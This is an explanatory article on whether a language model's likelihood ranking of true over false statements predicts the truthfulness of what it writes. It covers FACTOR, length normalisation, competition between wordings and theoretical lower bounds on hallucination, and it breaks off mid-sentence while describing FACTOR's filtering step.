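# Does a language model that ranks true statements above false ones also write true statements?

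## What is measured when a model ranks statements and when it writes

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers can measure how much factual information a model has absorbed from its training text in two ways. They can test whether the model gives a true statement a higher probability than false ones, or they can let the model write and check its claims. Ranking takes much less work, so evaluators often use it instead of checking written text. This works only to the extent that a model that ranks facts correctly also writes them correctly.

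### From token probabilities to sentences

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and it uses these probabilities both to rank statements and to write.

To find the probability of a longer text, evaluators multiply. If t is the text so far (the prefix) and c is a continuation made of tokens c₁ to cₘ, then

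$$p(c \mid t) = p(c_1 \mid t)\; p(c_2 \mid t, c_1) \cdots p(c_m \mid t, c_1, \ldots, c_{m-1})$$

This product is the likelihood of c after t. A product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny, so software adds their logarithms, which leaves the order of any two texts unchanged. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how the testing software they maintain does this calculation. One run of the model over a finished text gives the probabilities at every position, because all the tokens are already there.

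A model writes using the same probabilities, one token at a time. Software picks the next token by a rule called the decoding method, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it produces the same text on every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution or a cut-off has removed the least likely tokens. The decoding method therefore affects what the model writes but not the likelihood the model assigns to a given sentence.

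The same numbers also give perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a body of text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers have used perplexity as a rough proxy for factual knowledge. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) object in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* that many features of language affect perplexity and that it never directly compares a true statement with a false one.

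The choice of test also depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests in a chosen style. Biderman and colleagues consider likelihood tests especially useful for base models and weak models, whose probabilities can show some grasp of a task before they can write a decent answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, scores base models by likelihood and instruction-tuned models by their written answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, uses likelihood ranking for models with public weights and written answers for models whose companies don't release the probabilities. A gap between an open and a closed model's scores on that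 dataset may therefore partly reflect the difference in measurement.

### A ranking test, from prefix to score

Muhlgay and colleagues built a benchmark called FACTOR from Wikipedia articles, news reports and expert answers. In one example, the prefix ends by reporting that an official named Donne was appointed the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The true continuation is the next sentence in the source: "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote false variants. One replaces "became" with "declined the position of", another changes the date to 1987, and another changes "After" to "Before". The variants must be false, grammatical and close to the original in wording, which makes it harder for a model to distinguish them from the true sentence by style.

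Each test item pairs one true sentence with three false ones. The evaluator runs the model on the prefix followed by each sentence in turn, reads off the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens and averages them:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}$$

where |c| is the number of tokens. This is the length-normalised score. The model passes the item if the true sentence scores highest of the four, and FACTOR accuracy is the share of items passed, with 25% as the result of guessing. Other studies set one true statement against one false one and report pairwise ranking accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In neither case does the model write anything.

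Dividing a statement's log-probability by its length can change which statement the model ranks higher. The invented figures below use natural logarithms and one token per word.

| Part of the sentence | With "became" | With "declined the position of" |
|---|---|---|
| "After completing his term, he" | −10.0 (5 words) | −10.0 (5 words) |
| The edited words | −1.5 (1 word) | −8.0 (4 words) |
| "Chief Justice" to "1985" | −16.0 (8 words) | −14.5 (8 words) |
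| Sum (raw log-likelihood) | −27.5 | −32.5 |
| Average per word (length-normalised) | −1.96 | −1.91 |

The opening words contribute equally to both sentences' scores. After the edit, the probability of every word can differ, even for words the sentences share, because the preceding context is different. By raw likelihood, the true sentence is about 150 times as probable as the false one. The false sentence scores higher when the score is normalised for length, because it contains "the position of", whose words are easy to predict and make a title very likely to follow, and these predictable words raise its average.

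Normalising is still useful because every additional token lowers a raw log-likelihood, so the raw score can favour the shortest option (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*). Evaluators divide by different units. FACTOR and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) use tokens, *Global PIQA* uses bytes, and Qian and colleagues use characters. Another variant subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, to correct for phrases that are common regardless of the question. After any of these corrections, the score is no longer the probability that the model would produce the sentence, so a pass does not show that the true sentence is the more likely one.

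In lettered multiple choice, the prompt shows the question with all the options marked A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters, each of which is a single token. The order of the options can affect the result, which cannot happen when the evaluator scores each statement separately. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) therefore runs every lettered list once forwards and once reversed.

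Biderman and colleagues found that format strongly affected scores on the harder part of ARC, a question set that nearly always offers four options. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 56.7% when they ranked the full answers and 81.3% when they used letters. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Falcon presumably had the same knowledge in both runs and probably could not handle the lettered format, which Qian and colleagues also suspect of the small models they tested. They compared six Norwegian models, each trained on different data, and found that two plausible scoring setups ranked them in largely opposite order (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be complete reversal). The setups differed in five respects, including the use of letters, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of them. It does mean that a result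 from lettered questions may not hold for a ranking test on full statements.

### Judging what a model writes

To measure free generation on the Donne item, Muhlgay and colleagues first wrote down the smallest claim that the false variant alters: that Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu. They then cut the sentence off just before the edit and let the model continue from "After completing his term, he". A continuation might name the right office. It might also say something incompatible with that, or go on about his family. A human reader marks each text as true, false or neutral with respect to the one claim. With T true and F false texts, the factual accuracy of generation is

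$$\frac{T}{T+F}$$

and the neutral texts drop out. More than half of the texts in their study were neutral, so the formula's treatment of them is no small matter.

Suppose two models each write 100 continuations, and accuracy is the share of true texts among those that are either true or false. Model A writes 20 true, 30 false and 50 neutral texts, so its accuracy is 40%. Model B writes 12 true, 8 false and 80 neutral texts, so its accuracy is 60%. B is more reliable when it addresses the fact, but a reader would learn the fact from A more often. If neutral texts counted as failures, A would score 20% and B 12%. B's accuracy is also less certain because it is based on only 20 texts, compared with 50 for A.

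Refusals to answer raise the same difficulty. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with several methods meant to make answers more factual. On a thousand short factual questions, one of these methods, FLAME, raised the share of correct answers among attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But it also raised the share of questions the model declined from 81.2% to 85.1%, and the share answered correctly out of all thousand fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. The model had become more selective about which questions it answered, and nothing in these figures suggests that it had more facts available.

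Most measurements of free text check whatever claims the text contains, rather than starting from a chosen fact. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for short biographies of 183 people and split each biography into statements with one piece of information each, about 35 per text for ChatGPT. Human readers marked each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A model's score is the share of statements marked as supported, averaged over the biographies it did not decline to write. Irrelevant statements count in the denominator, unlike the neutral texts in the FACTOR study. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Based on the published totals, it would have scored about 65% without the irrelevant statements.

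Measures also differ in what they count as "not supported". *Beyond Precision* (2026) separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't cover. A measure with a single label for both counts a true claim as an error if the evidence doesn't cover it. The effect can be large. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the supported share fell by about twenty percentage points for the methods that write at length. Their automatic claim-splitter was also unstable, returning the same list of claims on two runs for fewer than half of the texts. Such noise weakens any correlation between a ranking score and a writing score, so a modest correlation may reflect the checking as much as the models.

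### Why evaluators rank instead of reading

The obvious reason to test ranking instead of writing is that it takes less time and money. Ranking takes one run of the model per option, while writing takes one run per token, and answers can be hundreds of tokens long. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, timed both on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with three models of one to seven billion parameters. On a single graphics card, writing answers took 30.5 minutes on average and ranking took 2.3 minutes. Across all their benchmarks, ranking was on average 35 times faster. The difference is greater for longer texts, which need a reader, whereas a program can compare a short TriviaQA answer with the reference. Min and colleagues paid about four dollars per biography for human checking.

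Evaluators also want control over which facts they test. Muhlgay and colleagues argue that when a model chooses what to mention, its score over-represents common facts at the expense of rare ones. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. A hospital that wants to know how accurate a model is about one class of drugs would learn little from texts in which the model chose what to mention. A ranking test can cover any fact for which somebody has a true sentence and can write a false one, including facts the model would rarely mention.

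Ranking tests can cover facts that never come up in a model's writing, but ranking those facts correctly has no effect on what anybody reads. Biderman and colleagues, who work mostly with ranking tests, acknowledge that generated text shows more directly how a model performs in ordinary use.

### One fact, two models, one change

Whether ranking predicts writing is really three questions, and they call for different experiments.

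One question is whether, within a single model, the statements it writes are true more often for facts it ranks correctly than for facts it ranks wrongly. If so, a ranking test can show which of the model's claims deserve distrust. Researchers can test this by comparing facts while keeping the model the same.

Another question is whether the model with the higher ranking accuracy also writes with higher factual accuracy. Larger models might do better on both measures simply because they are larger, even if the facts a model ranks correctly had nothing to do with the ones it writes correctly. Ranking might also separate a model's safe facts from its doubtful ones quite well, yet fail to show which of two models writes more accurately if they differ in how readily they make claims.

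A third question is whether a model's writing also improves when developers improve its ranking, either through further training or by intervening while the model runs. Comparing existing models cannot settle this, because the change may affect the ranking in a way that ordinary training does not. For example, further training could lower the probability of false sentences that the model would almost never have written anyway, which would raise the ranking score but leave the text much the same.

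Evidence on one of these questions does not carry over to the others. Hangya and colleagues, for example, compared scores on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about a passage, with scores for written answers on SQuAD, another reading test. Within each model, the two scores rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.79. But when they ranked the models by each score, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.30, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer could have used BoolQ scores to follow one model's progress on SQuAD, but not to choose between models.

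## What the probabilities guarantee and what they leave open

Take a prefix and one fact, for example the year in which an official took up a post. Any text that a model could write after the prefix states the fact correctly, contradicts it or does neither. Let T, F and N be the total probabilities of the true, false and neutral texts, so that T + F + N = 1. If software samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, a text that addresses the fact is true with probability

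$$\frac{T}{T+F}$$

The factual accuracy of generation is an estimate of this probability from a batch of texts.

A ranking test compares only two of these possible texts. In the invented figures for the Donne sentence, the true continuation had a likelihood of about one in a trillion and the false variant was less likely still, so the model would hardly ever write either sentence word for word. When it writes about Donne's career, it uses other sentences, and those make up nearly all of T and F. The ranking of the two test sentences predicts which claim the model will write more often only if the total probabilities of the other wordings of each claim are in the same order.

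### What a pass and a fail guarantee

The link is tightest when each answer has only one wording. Suppose the true answer has likelihood t, there are K false answers with likelihoods f₁ to f_K, and no other text addresses the fact. If the true answer outranks every false one, each f is smaller than t, so F is smaller than Kt and

$$\frac{T}{T+F} = \frac{t}{t+f_1+\cdots+f_K} > \frac{t}{t+Kt} = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

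The floor can't be higher, because all the false answers can have likelihoods just below t. It is 50% with one false answer, 25% with three, and 0.27% for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. Picking an answer uniformly at random gives exactly these accuracies, so ranking the true answer above every false one guarantees only that the model does better than random picking.

An invented example shows how little that can be. A model gives the true year a probability of 0.20, each of five false years 0.10, and neutral text 0.30. The true year is twice as likely as any rival, and the model passes all five comparisons. But the false years add up to 0.50, so T/(T+F) is 0.20/0.70, and only 29% of the claims are true. (Greedy decoding would turn the same probabilities into different text.)

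Even the floor of 1/(K+1) is guaranteed only if the test includes every false answer. Suppose an evaluator tests three false years, but the model's most likely mistake is a fourth. The true year can rank above all three tested years with a likelihood of 0.01 while the untested year has 0.60. Fewer than 2% of the model's claims would then be true. InstructGPT generated FACTOR's false variants, and nothing ensures that they include the errors the tested model is most likely to make.

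Failing an item is more informative than passing it, as long as the true answer has only one wording. If some false answer is at least as likely as the true one, F is at least as large as T, so accuracy cannot exceed 50%. In a test with three false answers, passing an item guarantees only that accuracy is above 25%, so accuracy on a passed item can be lower than on a failed one. Suppose a model passes 60% of the items and addresses all the facts equally often. Its overall accuracy could be as low as about 15%, if accuracy is near 25% on passed items and near zero on failed ones, or as high as 80%, if accuracy is near 100% on passed items and 50% on failed ones.

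The 50% ceiling no longer applies when the truth can be worded in several ways. Suppose eight true paraphrases have a probability of 0.05 each, one false string has 0.10, and neutral text has the remaining 0.50. Each paraphrase is less probable than the false string, so the model fails the ranking test whichever paraphrase the evaluator picks. But T is 0.40 and F is 0.10, so 80% of the claims the model writes are true.

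Both examples follow from one formula. If there are m true strings with an average likelihood of a, and K false strings with an average likelihood of b, then

$$\frac{T}{F} = \frac{m}{K}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

Comparing strings gives evidence about a/b but not about m/K. In the example with the years, a/b is 2 and m/K is 1/5, so there are 0.4 true claims for every false one. In the paraphrase example, a/b is 1/2 and m/K is 8, so there are four true claims for every false one.

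The likelihood of the true answer sets a minimum on the share of the model's claims that are true, which the comparison with a false answer doesn't. If t is that likelihood, and T and F are the total probabilities of true and false claims, then T is at least t and T + F is at most 1, so the share of true claims, T/(T+F), is at least t. If a model gives the true year a probability of 0.60, at least 60% of its claims about the year will be true, however many rivals there are. This minimum is useful for answers of one or two words, but for a full sentence with a likelihood of one in a trillion, it is too low to be useful.

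### Two models in the wrong order

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between models. For every fact, Model A has the distribution from the first example. Model B puts all its probability on a single year for each fact, and for half of the facts that year is false.

| | Model A, all facts | Model B, half of the facts | Model B, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| True year | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
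| False years | 0.10 for each of five | 0 | 0.70 for one of five |
| Neutral text | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True year outranks all five? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of claims that are true | 29% | 100% | 0% |

Model A ranks all the facts correctly, but only 29% of its claims are true, while Model B ranks half of them correctly and 50% of its claims are true. An evaluator who chose the model with the better ranking would pick the one whose claims are true less often. Both models address the fact in 70% of their texts, so the reversal can't be explained by one model writing more neutral text than the other.

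Within model B, however, the ranking test perfectly predicts whether a claim is true. The model's claims about a fact are all true if it ranks that fact correctly and all false if it doesn't.

### Competition between wordings

The paraphrase example simplifies a problem that evaluators have run into with real models. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that all the strings a model could write share a fixed total probability, so different wordings of the same answer compete for it. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub", which leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then score highest among the options even though the model would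 usually write a correct answer.

Their other example is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, ranks "USA" above "Canada", but if the evaluator replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. GPT-3 has the same information in both cases and would write the same answers. When it writes freely, "USA", "United States" and "United States of America" all count towards T. Holtzman and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that a written answer is likely to be valid if most of the probability goes to valid strings, however the model divides it among them.

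A follow-up paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each listed option ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all strings that express the same answer, including ℓ. After a question x, the total competition is

$$\sum_{\ell}\big(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

In the paraphrase example, a test that lists one of the eight true wordings leaves out the other seven, which have a total probability of 0.35. The false answer has no other wording, so the sum is 0.35.

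Nobody can list every synonym, but the paper also gives a condition under which competition cannot change the winner. The total probability of all unlisted strings must be smaller than the gap between the two most likely options. Suppose these options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20, and the unlisted strings have the remaining 0.25. Even if every unlisted string meant the same as the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45. Evaluators can check this condition for one-word answers. For full sentences it almost never holds, because the listed sentences together have almost none of the probability.

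To correct for competition, Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's likelihood after the question by its likelihood after a short neutral lead-in, which discounts phrases that are common regardless of the question. For example, after "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher likelihood than "it was 3 AM". Dividing each likelihood by the phrase's likelihood after "because" alone gives "it was 3 AM" the higher score.

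The choice of score greatly affects measured accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% by raw likelihood, 43.8% by the length-normalised score and 58.0% by the corrected score. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending of a passage, the same model scored 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%, in the same order. The evaluators changed only the formula they applied to the model's probabilities, so accuracy varied by more than twenty points on each test without any change in what GPT-3 would have written in answer to the questions.

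To test whether competition between wordings caused the low raw scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items. They scored the same sentence after each option, for example "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of scoring each option after the same premise. Because the scored string is always the same, no wordings compete. In the usual direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as likely if these are natural logarithms. In the reversed direction, "the bar closed" had a log-likelihood of about −12 after either option.

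They conclude that competition is the main reason raw likelihood does worse than their corrected score. The accuracy figures support this less clearly than the single item. Of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested, four scored higher by raw likelihood on the reversed items, one scored the same and three scored lower, including the largest, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences may read less naturally, which could hide a gain. Competition clearly distorts some comparisons, but the experiment does not show how many failures it causes.

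### Length-normalised scores and sampling

Length normalisation adds a problem of its own. Researchers still use it as a measure of how strongly a model favours an answer. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from the training data to a model's outputs, takes the n-th root of the likelihood of an answer with n tokens:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \big(P(a_1 \mid q)\,P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\cdots P(a_n \mid q, a_1,\ldots,a_{n-1})\big)^{1/n}$$

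The normalised probability is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, so it ranks answers in the same order as the length-normalised score. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. Its likelihood is 0.081, so sampling would produce it in about 8% of attempts. Its normalised probability is 0.43, because the two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 raise the average log-probability.

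Despite their name, normalised probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If a model can give four answers, each with two tokens and a likelihood of 0.25, the likelihoods add up to 1, but the normalised values are 0.5 each and add up to 2. Dividing by the total would fix this small example but not open-ended text, because the number of possible texts grows so fast with length. If a vocabulary has ten tokens that are all equally likely at every step, every text has a normalised probability of 0.1. The hundred texts with two tokens then have values that add up to 10, and the million texts with six tokens have values that add up to 100,000. Sampling in proportion to these values would usually produce a text of the maximum length allowed.

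In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) object to length-normalised ranking accuracy on the grounds that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalised likelihood, so the ranking may have no practical meaning. They still report accuracy with and without normalisation, using pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained on such preferences, gave the preferred answer the higher normalised score in 54% of pairs and the higher raw likelihood in 42%. The two figures give opposite impressions of whether the model's probabilities lean towards the preferred answers.

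Holtzman and colleagues suggest why normalising by length still often helps. The usual ways of splitting text into tokens produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a phrase roughly reflects how rare the phrase is. Dividing by length may then act as a crude version of their own correction. If so, the normalised score could be a better sign than the raw likelihood of what information a model holds, but a worse sign of how often the model would write a particular string.

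Even the weak floor of 1/(K+1) does not hold for FACTOR, because FACTOR uses the normalised score. A true sentence can win on that score in the same way as the false Donne sentence did, so a model can pass an item while giving a false variant far more probability. Any connection between FACTOR accuracy and what a model writes therefore depends on empirical facts about language and models, and does not follow from the arithmetic.

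### A lower bound on errors in writing

The examples so far concern a handful of strings, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about all the errors a model could write. It connects writing to the task of deciding whether a given string is valid or an error. Any language model can do this task by accepting every string whose likelihood exceeds a fixed threshold. The theorem shows that a model that sorts strings badly in this way must also write errors often.

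The simplest version has no prompts. The plausible texts consist of k valid strings and K errors. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution, p̂, gives to the errors. A neutral text or an "I don't know" counts as valid, so err corresponds to F rather than F/(T+F). In the example with the five false years, err would be 50%, although 71% of the claims are false.

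The sorting task draws half of its strings from p and half uniformly at random from the K errors. The model accepts a string x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/K and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call the share of wrong decisions err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?". One more quantity, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. Let A be the set of all strings above the threshold. Then δ is the difference, in absolute value, between the probability that the model gives to A and the probability that the training distribution gives to A. For any model and any error-free training distribution,

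$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{k}{K} \;-\; \delta$$

When the model responds to prompts, k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and K is the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. The inequality has the same form, and the threshold is still 1/K.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately, starting with errors that the model wrongly accepts. The sorting task draws each such error with probability 1/(2K), so each adds 1/(2K) to err_iiv, the rate of sorting mistakes. The model accepts an error only if its likelihood exceeds 1/K, and this full likelihood counts towards err, the rate of writing errors. Each wrongly accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

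The model wrongly rejects valid strings that fall below the threshold. Let p(B) be the training distribution's total probability for strings below the threshold. All of these strings that have probability under p are valid, because p contains no errors. Half of the sorting task comes from p, so rejecting them adds p(B)/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model gives strings below the threshold a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most k/K of this belongs to valid strings, since there are at most k of them and each has a likelihood of at most 1/K. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − k/K, must belong to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

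Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. For a numerical example, suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80% of the people in a test and writes them with certainty, but picks one of 365 dates at random for the other 20%. Each question has one valid answer and 364 errors, so k/K is 0.27%, and the threshold is 1/364.

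A randomly picked date has a likelihood of 1/365, which is just below the threshold. The model therefore rejects the true dates for the 20% of birthdays it hasn't learned and makes no other sorting mistakes. True dates make up half of the task, so err_iiv is 10%. Only the learned birthdays are above the threshold, and both the model and the training distribution give them a total probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The theorem requires an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.27%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

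### Why good sorting guarantees so little

The inequality sets a minimum for the rate of errors in what a model writes, but no maximum. Suppose that for every person, a model gives half of its probability to the true birthday and half to one wrong date. Both dates are far above the threshold of 0.27%, and the other 363 wrong dates are below it. A wrong date drawn at random is the one above the threshold only once in 364 times, so err_iiv is 0.14% and the model sorts 99.86% of strings correctly. When it writes, however, it is wrong half of the time. Doubling err_iiv gives 0.27%, and subtracting k/K leaves zero, so the minimum error rate set by the theorem is zero.

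Kalai and colleagues describe writing without errors as harder than telling valid strings from errors, and this case illustrates why. A sorting test with randomly drawn errors gives every wrong date equal weight, but when the model writes, each wrong date counts in proportion to how likely the model is to produce it. A wrong date that the model writes constantly is therefore a negligible part of the test. A ranking test has the same weakness if the evaluator picks the false statement without knowing which mistakes the model makes most often.

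A threshold also differs from a pairwise ranking because it compares each string with a fixed likelihood rather than with another string. Suppose a model gives the true birthday a likelihood of 0.27400% and each of the 364 wrong dates about 0.27397%. The true date ranks above every wrong date, so ranking accuracy is 100%. But the threshold is 0.27473%, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. Then err_iiv is 50%, and the theorem requires an error rate of at least 99.7%, which the model has. An evaluator who used 100% minus ranking accuracy in place of err_iiv would wrongly conclude that the theorem required no errors.

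For questions with exactly one right answer among C options and no way to decline, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without the calibration term:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\cdot\text{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest share of sorting mistakes that any model in a given family can reach with any threshold. One example uses trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", and the possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability after either prompt. At least half of its sorting decisions are therefore wrong, and since C is 2, its error rate is at least 50%. This version sets a limit for a whole family of models, so an evaluator can't replace opt, the family's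 minimum, with one model's measured score.

### What the calibration term requires

The bound is useful only if δ is small, which is a much weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense. Calibration usually means that events happen as often as forecast, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. To check δ, an auditor could collect training texts and texts that the model has written, and compare the share of each group to which the model gives a probability above 1/K. If the shares are equal, δ is zero. The model that gives half of its probability to a wrong date passes this check, because all of its own answers and all of the true dates are above the threshold. A model that gives every string the same probability also passes.

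Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for expecting a small δ in base models. Training adjusts the model to make the training text as likely as possible. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the training loss initially changes at a rate whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller factor would lower the loss, so training hasn't finished. The argument assumes the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

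Further training to follow instructions or match preferences has other aims, and δ can then grow. In OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the probabilities of the answer letters A to D on multiple-choice questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about the likelihoods of full texts.

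When δ is large, the bound can allow an error rate of zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" is an example. Suppose 10% of the training answers are "I don't know" and 90% are true dates. The model gives the true dates no probability and rejects them all, so twice err_iiv is 90%. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%, compared with 10% in the training distribution, so δ is also 90%. The two terms cancel, which is consistent with the fact that the model never writes an error. Kalai and colleagues therefore claim that errors are inevitable only for base models.

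In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again trace a pressure towards false statements to how models learn to predict the next word in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*. To apply the inequality to a real model, someone would have to count the plausible errors for each prompt, which is easy for birthdays and close to impossible for biographies.

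### Facts that no rule can predict

The theorem grew out of an earlier one about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use the example of what a named person ate for lunch, where and on which day. If the training text doesn't mention the lunch, the model has no basis for telling the truth from thousands of plausible alternatives. Kalai and Vempala estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. This is an old statistical method. If half of the items in a sample have turned up only once, about half of further draws will probably be new.

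Write MF for the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, and n for the number of documents. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\cdot\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose half the facts appear once, miscalibration is 5%, there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and the model has seen a million documents. The last two terms come to 0.03% and 0.7%, and the model must make false claims in at least 44% of its texts. The result assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true.

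In this earlier work, calibration applies to facts rather than strings. Kalai and Vempala add up the probabilities of all the texts that express a fact, as T does, because a fact has many wordings and the likelihood of any single one means little. They note that trigram models are well calibrated word by word and still write mostly gibberish. But calibration over facts may be impossible to measure in practice, since measuring it requires finding all the wordings.

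The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and to "I don't know", assuming that each fact has only one wording. For birthdays, it also shows how close a model's error rate can get to the lower bound. Suppose there are 100 million training examples, and 20% of them are birthdays that appear once. A model with δ equal to zero must then have an error rate of at least about 18.0%, and Kalai and colleagues describe a learning method that would stay below about 20.1%. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to 7.7% because the allowance for chance is larger.

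Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid false claims by giving up calibration. They look at the probability a model gives to statements that weren't in its training text, which they call innovation. Suppose a world has at most a thousand facts and a million unseen statements, each equally likely to be true. An unseen statement then has at most one chance in a thousand of being true. If a model gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements, the expected share of false statements in its writing is at least 29.97%, whether it is calibrated or not. Only a model that repeats what it has seen can avoid these errors. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever a model can infer new truths from a pattern, as in arithmetic.

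When a model has not learned such facts, its accuracy falls in both ranking and writing, but further in writing. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, a model has a 50% chance of ranking the true date above one false date, a 25% chance of ranking it above three, and a 0.27% chance of writing it. Suppose a model gives the right answer with certainty for a share q of the facts and picks uniformly at random for the rest. Its pairwise ranking accuracy is (1 + q)/2, and its writing accuracy is very close to q. A model with q at 80% ranks 90% of pairs correctly and writes about 80% true claims, and a model with q at 60% ranks 80% correctly and writes about 60%. Among models of this kind, ranking accuracy therefore predicts how truthfully each one writes. Model A doesn't fit this pattern because it makes each true year only modestly more probable than each of many false years,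 and model B doesn't fit because it assigns certainty to false answers.

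## The FACTOR experiment: ranking and writing about the same facts

The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a model that ranks true statements above false ones also writes true statements, so answering the question requires measuring both on the same facts. Muhlgay and colleagues did this for two models. They ranked true and false sentences from Wikipedia by the likelihood each model assigned them, then had each model write about the facts in those sentences. Human readers checked about a thousand of the short texts.

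### Making the false sentences

To build each FACTOR item, Muhlgay and colleagues picked one sentence of at least ten words from a document, skipping headlines, and kept everything before it as the prefix. A program then identified which kinds of error could be introduced into the sentence. An entity error needs a noun, a predicate error needs a verb, and a coreference error needs a pronoun to switch. A circumstance error needs a place or a time, and a link error needs a word such as "after" that connects two events.

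For each suitable kind of error, InstructGPT received a prompt with worked examples and wrote several contradictions at once, which gave more varied results than asking for them one at a time. To keep the changes small, it had to write each planned edit before the altered sentence.

Some of the variants didn't contradict the original, and others read badly, so Muhlgay and colleagues applied two filters. The first used a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, and kept a variant if the model gave contradiction a probability above 0.6. That threshold would have removed 87.5% of the coreference errors, so they lowered it to 0.3 for those, which still removed 75%.

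The second filter used GPT-2 Small, an early and weak language model, to remove clumsy sentences. If c⁺ is the true sentence, a false variant c survived only if

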